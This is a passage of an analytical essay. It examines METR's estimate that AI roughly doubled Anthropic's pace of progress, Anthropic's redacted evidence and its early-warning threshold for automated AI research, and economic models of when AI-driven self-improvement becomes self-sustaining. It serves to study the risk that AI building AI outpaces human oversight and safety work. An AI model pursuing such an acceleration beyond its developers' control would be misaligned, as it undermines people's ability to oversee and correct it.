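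The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which is weaker evidence of a large acceleration. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It also noted that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025. Part of the 1.9 would then reflect Anthropic catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a company can learn from what its rivals have already shown to work.

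METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after an earlier speed-up. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already nearly doubled in pace in early 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's new pace is therefore fast compared with a period that was already fast.

The 1.9 figure is therefore more impressive than it first looks. But the 2024 speed-up also shows that the pace of progress can nearly double when researchers find a better way to train models, even with AI doing little of the research. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of them, an index built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

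Most of METR's team judged, from all the evidence they had seen and not just AECI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because METR was unsure how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to broader work.

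AI seems likely to be speeding up Anthropic's progress to some degree. The published index can't establish a twofold speedup, and anyone who accepts that figure is mostly trusting METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, doesn't account for the acceleration. It could check this directly because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each part of the process.

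The arithmetic helps explain why this was one of the easier questions. Compute had already been growing, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. Suppose Anthropic's physical compute grows fourfold a year and its compute multipliers, the discoveries that get more from the same hardware, add another factor of four. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year for capability to improve twice as fast. With the multipliers unchanged, physical compute would have to grow 64-fold a year, which would be easy to see in a company's records.

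The speed-up could also have come from hiring more good researchers, giving them more chips for small experiments, or making a lucky discovery. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Another researcher described how AI could have this effect. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more ideas. Wen and colleagues thought AI might make up for a lack of research taste in the same way.

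METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times as fast. If progress was actually only 1.3 times as fast, the same share would mean 1.06 times as fast without AI. The guess about AI's share is therefore of little use without a good estimate of the total speedup.

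The timing is also a difficulty for METR's 80% figure. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude was much less capable, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role then. For AI to account for 80% a year later, those factors must have mostly faded while AI's contribution grew quickly enough to keep up the pace. That could easily happen, since a better training method might give one large gain and then no more. But if the original factors were still at work in October 2026, the 80% figure is too high.

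AI was still helping people rather than replacing them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon do so.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's published table of missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods instead of more hardware. A reader who wanted to check the 80% figure would start with those estimates, because AI research assistance should affect algorithmic progress first.

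Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa quotes his post on X: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

His reason for them is believable. A compute multiplier is valuable because competitors don't have it, and they could learn from a chart of algorithmic progress which kind of work is paying off. If Anthropic is right that a faster race is dangerous, publishing the chart would also add to the danger. But any AI company could use the same argument to withhold the best evidence about its own acceleration indefinitely.

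Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public index. That fits with how METR reached its twofold estimate. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together, so even a reader who could see all of it might not know the answer.

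### Eight times the code, four times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. In March, its researchers estimated that they produced 4 times as much with AI as without it. METR estimated that the models' progress had sped up by a factor of about 2. These figures measure different things, and an increase in code leads to a smaller increase in researchers' output, which in turn leads to a smaller speed-up in the models' progress.

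Coding is only part of a researcher's work, so Kwa's formula implies that a researcher who produces 8 times as much code is only about 2.8 times as productive, assuming that AI helps with nothing else. Anthropic's researchers may have given a higher figure because AI also helps them read, plan and analyse results, or because they overestimated the gain.

They may also have been thinking of speed when the question was about value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. Someone who finishes a small task ten times as fast hasn't produced ten times the value if the task hardly mattered. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

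Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* illustrates how large a true fourfold gain would be. It describes a company choosing between two options for its technical staff. They can keep their AI tools, or they can give them up and do all their work four times as fast, including coding, meetings and thinking. If AI really made staff four times as productive, the company would value the two options equally. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

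The gain shrinks again between researchers' work and their discoveries, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and AI doesn't give them more chips. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of the gain in labour. Researchers who are 4 times as productive would find compute multipliers twice as fast.

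The multipliers, in turn, are only part of progress. Physical compute supplies the rest, and it keeps growing at its old rate. Let $L$ be the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity and $s$ the share of earlier progress that came from compute multipliers. In symbols, Cotra's assumptions amount to

$$\text{speed-up in progress} = 1 + s\left(\sqrt{L} - 1\right)$$

Cotra thinks multipliers would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which corresponds to an $s$ between two thirds and one half. The table shows the formula's results for several values of $L$.

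| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up in progress if $s$ = 1/2 | Speed-up in progress if $s$ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83, from Kwa's model | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| 4, from the March poll | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 12, from polls in October | 2.23 | 2.64 |

The figures from spring don't conflict with METR's estimate, but they can't fully explain it. A fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 6 to 9 times as productive. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, about 5 to 7 times would be enough.

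Cotra argues that the real requirement is higher. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She guesses that by October they needed roughly a tenfold gain, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

AI probably did help more in October than in March. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. The match is weak support, because modest changes to her assumptions would change the estimate a lot, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If staff overestimated by a factor of three, their true gain would be about 4 times, and the formula would again give a speed-up of only 1.5 to 1.7 times.

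### The February risk report

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had publicly discussed its own acceleration in the risk reports it publishes every few months. In them, the company argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews the section on automated research and development.

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic argued that these models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model, internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR noted in its updated review that the report relied heavily on this non-public evidence.

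METR sharply criticised the report in May, finding that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and a single answer can noticeably change the result of such a small survey.

Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate research. METR's more important objection was that AI could make research much faster well before then, which could also be dangerous. If AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest, research isn't fully automated, but the company might already be moving faster than its safety work can keep up with.

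METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report gave poor reasons for this conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because, by then, its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key areas and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

### The early-warning threshold

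In July Anthropic updated the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that tie its safeguards to what its models can do. The new version measures acceleration, which METR had said was missing from the February argument. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
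2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The policy calls this "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR refers to an early-warning threshold. This is evidently the same threshold, since METR's dispute with Anthropic is about a factor of 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was the first to apply the new threshold. It covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to Benzinga's summary of the public version, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's main software. AI also made research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

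METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two".

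METR was right about this. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and won't guess that the company thought it plausible that the speedup had already passed 2. The uncertainty METR later found is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had called the August report moderately good news, provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The private wording is a reason to trust that assumption a little less.

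METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early-warning threshold with them. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

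Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Cotra reports that the company said in its stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's findings and the wording of the policy.

Each part of the definition is open to disagreement. The policy refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where models improve fastest. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, its fastest sustained rate was higher than the average, and today's multiple is lower than METR's estimate. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in the best sustained stretch, a new rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average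 but only 1.6 times the best.

Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic only has to expect such a pace, and the pace only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. A company that forecast faster progress and had good reason to credit AI would meet both conditions before anyone could confirm the acceleration.

The evidence makes it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. That should be enough for the company to act as if it had, because waiting until everyone agrees on the measurement would defeat the purpose of an early warning. Anthropic's prospectus also shows that the company no longer regards the crossing as remote.

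### Other companies and the rate of discovery

Google DeepMind, which also uses AI heavily in its own work, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Its chief later attributed part of the laboratory's success to self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build the next models. The two statements may be compatible, because if discoveries keep getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal just by keeping progress at its old pace. An executive's general remark is also weaker evidence than a report on whether progress has sped up.

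The October report is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figure. If two companies with comparable tools get such different results, either Anthropic uses AI much better or part of its acceleration has another cause. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers is another reason for caution, though neither result shows which explanation is right.

Revenue is a poor proxy for progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The growth rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had been growing 10-fold a year while OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold, came to make up more of the total, which raises the combined rate even if no company grows faster than before.

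Counting discoveries is a more direct measure, and it avoids having to decide how much a point on an index is worth. If researchers used to find 10 serious software flaws a month and now find 20, the rate has doubled. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms more frequent.

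Counts of discoveries are also hard to interpret, because more people may be looking and AI makes it easy to find minor flaws that nobody would have bothered to report. Serious discoveries are so rare that a few good months can look like a trend. The study came out before AI's major mathematical results of the autumn, so it doesn't include them. Those results show that AI can speed up mathematics, but progress at an AI company also depends on expensive training runs, which mathematicians don't need.

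The record of algorithms comes closest to AI research. METR had already tried something similar in April. It sorted the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, into those from people and those from AI agents. Anyone can see who contributed what in a public contest. Anthropic's equivalent discoveries are the compute multipliers, which it keeps secret, so no public count can include them.

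## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, the company might settle at the new pace, as a factory does after it installs better machines. Or progress might keep accelerating, as better models speed up the research that produces still better models. After about a year of faster progress, it is hard to tell a one-time gain from the start of a feedback loop.

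### A model of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR and seven other economists work out when such a loop keeps accelerating (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean such different things. In a July summary with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) instead ask whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no researchers or chips.

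| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Algorithmic efficiency. If $A$ doubles, training an equally capable model takes half the compute |
| $\dot{A}$ | The rate at which $A$ rises, or how much improvement researchers find per year |
| $C$ | The capability of the company's models |
| $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ | An elasticity, the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1% |

People and AI models find better algorithms. The company uses those algorithms and its training compute to produce more capable models, which help find the next algorithms. The strength of this loop is $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$, the effect of capability on discovery, multiplied by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the effect of better algorithms on capability.

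Past discoveries also affect new ones without any help from AI, because they open up further ideas and use up the easy ones. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ measures the net effect. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The threshold is 1 because the model measures progress as percentage growth. If efficiency doubles and researchers then find twice as much improvement per year, efficiency still grows by the same percentage. Growth speeds up only if they find more than twice as much.

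Here are two invented cases. In both, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2% and directly makes discovery 0.3% faster. In one, 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%, so the total is 0.3 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5. In the other, it speeds up discovery by only 0.1%, and the total is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1-\text{total}}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones go like this:

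| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if the total is 1.5 | Months needed if the total is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |

In the 1.5 case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Economists call this an explosion. The doublings couldn't actually go on forever, because chips, data or ideas would run short and the elasticities would fall, but a company could complete many of them first. In the 0.5 case, AI still helps and the models still improve, but five doublings take more than eleven years.

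Cunningham and colleagues show that even a fully automated laboratory can slow down if each discovery makes the next one much harder, so full automation might not lead to Good's intelligence explosion. The speed-up can also feed on itself without full automation, if the models help the staff enough.

### How close Anthropic is to the threshold

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experiments into one quantity, research effort $R$, and rewrite the condition as

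$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Their ratio, $g_A/g_R$, measures how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. In the paper's data, efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index and estimates $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

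Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as staff estimated in March, each point added about 9%, a little over half of the 15% needed for the loop.

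An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, though. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, and the loop was already past the threshold. The code figures suggest that much of the gain did come late. But staff were estimating their own output, and research effort includes experiments as well as labour. If a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, those last eight points added about 9% each. The two corrections happen to cancel out, but that doesn't make the answer more reliable.

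Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any particular brake, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether labour can replace compute

AI adds research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists call labour and compute substitutes if labour can replace compute, as when a clever researcher learns from one experiment what others learn from ten. The two are complements if extra ideas are useless without extra chips to test them.

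The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Kwa used for code and other work, also measures this. The table shows how a hypothetical laboratory fares when research labour grows but the compute for experiments stays fixed. Labour and compute start out equally important.

| Growth in research labour | Research effort if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Research effort if $\sigma$ = 1 | Research effort if $\sigma$ = 2 |
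|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If AI researchers and compute are strong complements, a thousand times as many researchers with the same compute would achieve little more than ten times as many would. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

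They got two opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, $\sigma$ was 2.58, because companies had shifted heavily towards the cheaper input, as they would if compute could easily replace people. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and people are perfect complements. The estimates differ because frontier models grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation got cheaper.

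Whitfill and Wu think an explosion from better software alone is at least possible if $\sigma$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion would require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The data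 also come from a period when AI did hardly any research, and AI labour may replace compute more or less easily than human labour does.

### Barnett's objection and better algorithms

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which builds practice environments for training AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that he responded to Anthropic's essay by pointing to "data and compute bottlenecks". On this view, an AI company that automates its researchers still needs chips and good training data, and it can't produce either quickly.

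The usual reply is that better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same point about data, arguing that software progress by definition means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Anthropic's compute multipliers are examples of this progress.

This reply works for training but less well for experiments. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research, enough for ten frontier-sized experiments at 10 units each. A discovery then halves the compute needed to train the same model, so the company could run 20 experiments. But if it uses the discovery to train a better frontier model that again takes 10 units, it can run only ten experiments at the new frontier. The reply therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from models well below the frontier.

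Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling $A$ alone leaves capability at 10,000, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. Doubling $T$ as well raises capability to 40,000. If AI development works this way, even brilliant AI researchers would soon stop making progress on a fixed set of chips.

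The real world is less extreme, but the authors accept evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. Forethought, which is generally sceptical of bottlenecks, says this bottleneck could very plausibly block an explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, the return to research in the calibration falls from 1 to 0.5. Each index point would then have to raise research effort by about 31%, rather than 15%. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

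Compute can grow too. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this economic loop adds to the software loop. If the software loop has a bit over half the required strength, the economic loop would have to supply the rest. The economic loop is slower because it requires building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

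### Ideas that get harder to find

In industries from farming to semiconductors, a steady rate of progress has required more and more research effort. AI research has followed the same pattern so far, with companies roughly tripling their effort each year to keep tripling algorithmic efficiency. If effort had stopped growing, progress would have slowed.

The steepness of this decline depends on how fast efficiency grew, and estimates of that growth differ widely. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' condition to several of the estimates they list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

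| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, frontier-sized models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training, used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.10 | 7% |

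If the highest estimate is right, the threshold is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for today's models. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a number that researchers estimate at anywhere from 1.5 to 10. Anthropic has a much better idea of its own figure, but it redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

AI may also find only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches fills many baskets on its first day and few after that, and a thousand such robots would only clear those branches sooner. The gain lasts only if each new robot can reach higher than the last.

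Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun fits the apple-picking analogy. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found its first speed-ups cheaply, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, but its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and a newer model might get further.

Some gains, like the speed-ups in Anthropic's training-code test, have a natural ceiling, while others have no obvious limit. A burst of software progress could look like the start of a feedback loop for several months, then stop as it nears its ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

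### Training runs take time

In the paper's equations, every discovery improves the models immediately. In practice, most discoveries improve them only after a training run. In the accelerating example above, the seventh doubling would take about six weeks. If training a new model takes two months, the company can't complete that doubling on schedule, however good its researchers are.

The company could shorten its training runs. An algorithm that is four times as efficient trains an equally capable model in two weeks instead of eight, on the same chips. To get a more capable model from those chips, the company would have to train for longer than two weeks.

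Improvements to the tools around a model, or to the code that runs it, need no new training run and can take effect within hours. The time it takes to train a new model is therefore more likely to make an acceleration less abrupt than to prevent it.

### Whether people's judgement stays scarce

By Amdahl's law, any work that only people can do will eventually limit the pace of research. In the model, scarce judgement lowers $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. More capable AI systems add less and less research effort, because their work can't proceed until somebody decides what is worth doing.

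The disagreement reached a wider public in August through a TIME report, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, in which Booth (2026) asked whether to believe the AI builders who fear that progress will soon "accelerate violently". TIME interviewed experts including Helen Toner, co-author of *When AI Builds AI*.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides in more detail. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects that AI researchers will fairly quickly find an algorithm that learns from far less data. People prove that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Such an algorithm could pick up new skills from a few real examples.

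Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, thinks the loop would run into trouble before that. AI research involves skills that people learn on the job, such as taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, so there is no record of it to train AI on. Reed thinks that recording it would take months and that the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to the process.

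Peter McIntyre's experience supports Reed. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for several frontier AI companies, and he says the work depends heavily on a small number of human experts. If a company tries to expand the work too quickly, he says, "you'll just produce slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

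Forethought replies that AI companies have complete access to their own workplace, so they can see where a model fails at research and build training data for those failures. Anthropic already has logs of its researchers' decisions and used them to build CoBench. The logs show which experiments a researcher chose and how they turned out, but not how the rejected experiments would have turned out. Training good research taste probably requires some of that missing information.

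Forethought expects data problems to slow progress. Companies now improve their data largely by copying what human experts can do. Once models are better than those experts, AI will have to create better examples from scratch. Models also learned current techniques from millions of human-written tutorials and programs, which won't exist for new techniques. But Forethought argues that these problems slow every stage by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

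The argument fails if the handicap grows. If the steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would have without it, each takes 18 months and there is no acceleration. Nobody has data on training models to be much better at research than human experts, so a constant handicap is an assumption. It seems reasonable for tasks where AI can check its own work, but doubtful for choosing research directions, where good feedback is already rare.

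### Forecasts by Clark and the AI Futures Project

In *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue containing *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) worded his forecast for the end of 2028 in two ways. He first saw "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He later gave "a ~60% chance" to a frontier model training its successor by itself. The later version is easier to check, because people could argue for years about what a system could plausibly do.

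Clark based the forecast on public benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. On PostTrainBench, where AI systems fine-tune small open models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by skilled people. He concluded that AI can automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but wasn't sure how much of AI research. He thought AI had produced nothing as striking in the ten years since Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and counted that as weak evidence against his view. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 make that objection much weaker.

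His forecast is about automation, so it could come true without an explosion. He also seems to expect acceleration, since he told Axios in May that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is now more confident than Clark about 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Clark gave 30% for 2027, but for a somewhat different milestone and before METR's assessment.

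That assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several methods:

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
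| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since they all draw on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2-fold, and most of the surprise would disappear. The earliest date is the least stable. When the forecasters required their full model to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, it gave later dates.

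Another of their methods bears directly on the loop. They infer that each point on the capability index must recently have added more to research productivity than the point before. If the gain per point keeps rising linearly, they get a date of July or December 2027, depending on when the rise began. Cunningham and colleagues could only average this gain over 16 points, so if it is rising, their 9% is out of date.

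In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three revisions in the same direction may mean that the group's earlier forecasts were too cautious, or that it follows the latest news too closely. But Kokotajlo had also moved his dates later before 2026, so not all of the group's revisions have been toward earlier dates.

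Modelling choices alone can move the predicted date by years. Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the group's model, which METR published in February, predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. It came before Mythos and most of the evidence for acceleration, so a new run would probably give an earlier date.

### What to look for in 2027

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. An AI company could gather such evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more AI labour, more compute for experiments, or both. If teams with ten times the AI labour made far more progress on the same compute, the case for a feedback loop would be much stronger. If they mostly waited for compute, Barnett would look right. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest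 asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A slowdown in chip supply would test whether the speed-up can feed on itself. If a company's compute grew more slowly in 2027 and its models still improved faster and faster, better algorithms would have to be making up the difference. If progress slowed along with compute growth, the recent speed-up was probably a one-off gain on top of a trend that depends on chips. If compute kept growing steadily, both explanations would remain possible.

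The NanoGPT test is easy to repeat with each new model. If agents keep finding speed-ups after tens of thousands of dollars of spending, then models are getting better at finding the harder improvements. If every new model finds a few quick improvements and then levels off at about the same cost, that supports the view that agents find only the easy ones. It would matter even more if AI started to produce new model designs as well as faster code, because the gains from new designs have no obvious limit.

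Hiring would provide evidence about AI's research judgement. A company that could replace its best researchers with AI would have little reason to keep competing for them, so if salaries for top researchers are still rising at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast has probably failed. Clark's forecast runs for another year, but he also expected a smaller demonstration within a year or two of May 2026, in which a model below the frontier trains its own successor from start to finish. Anthropic, OpenAI or a university could attempt that at modest cost, then test whether the successor is better at training a model than its predecessor was.

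## Whether people can oversee AI that builds AI

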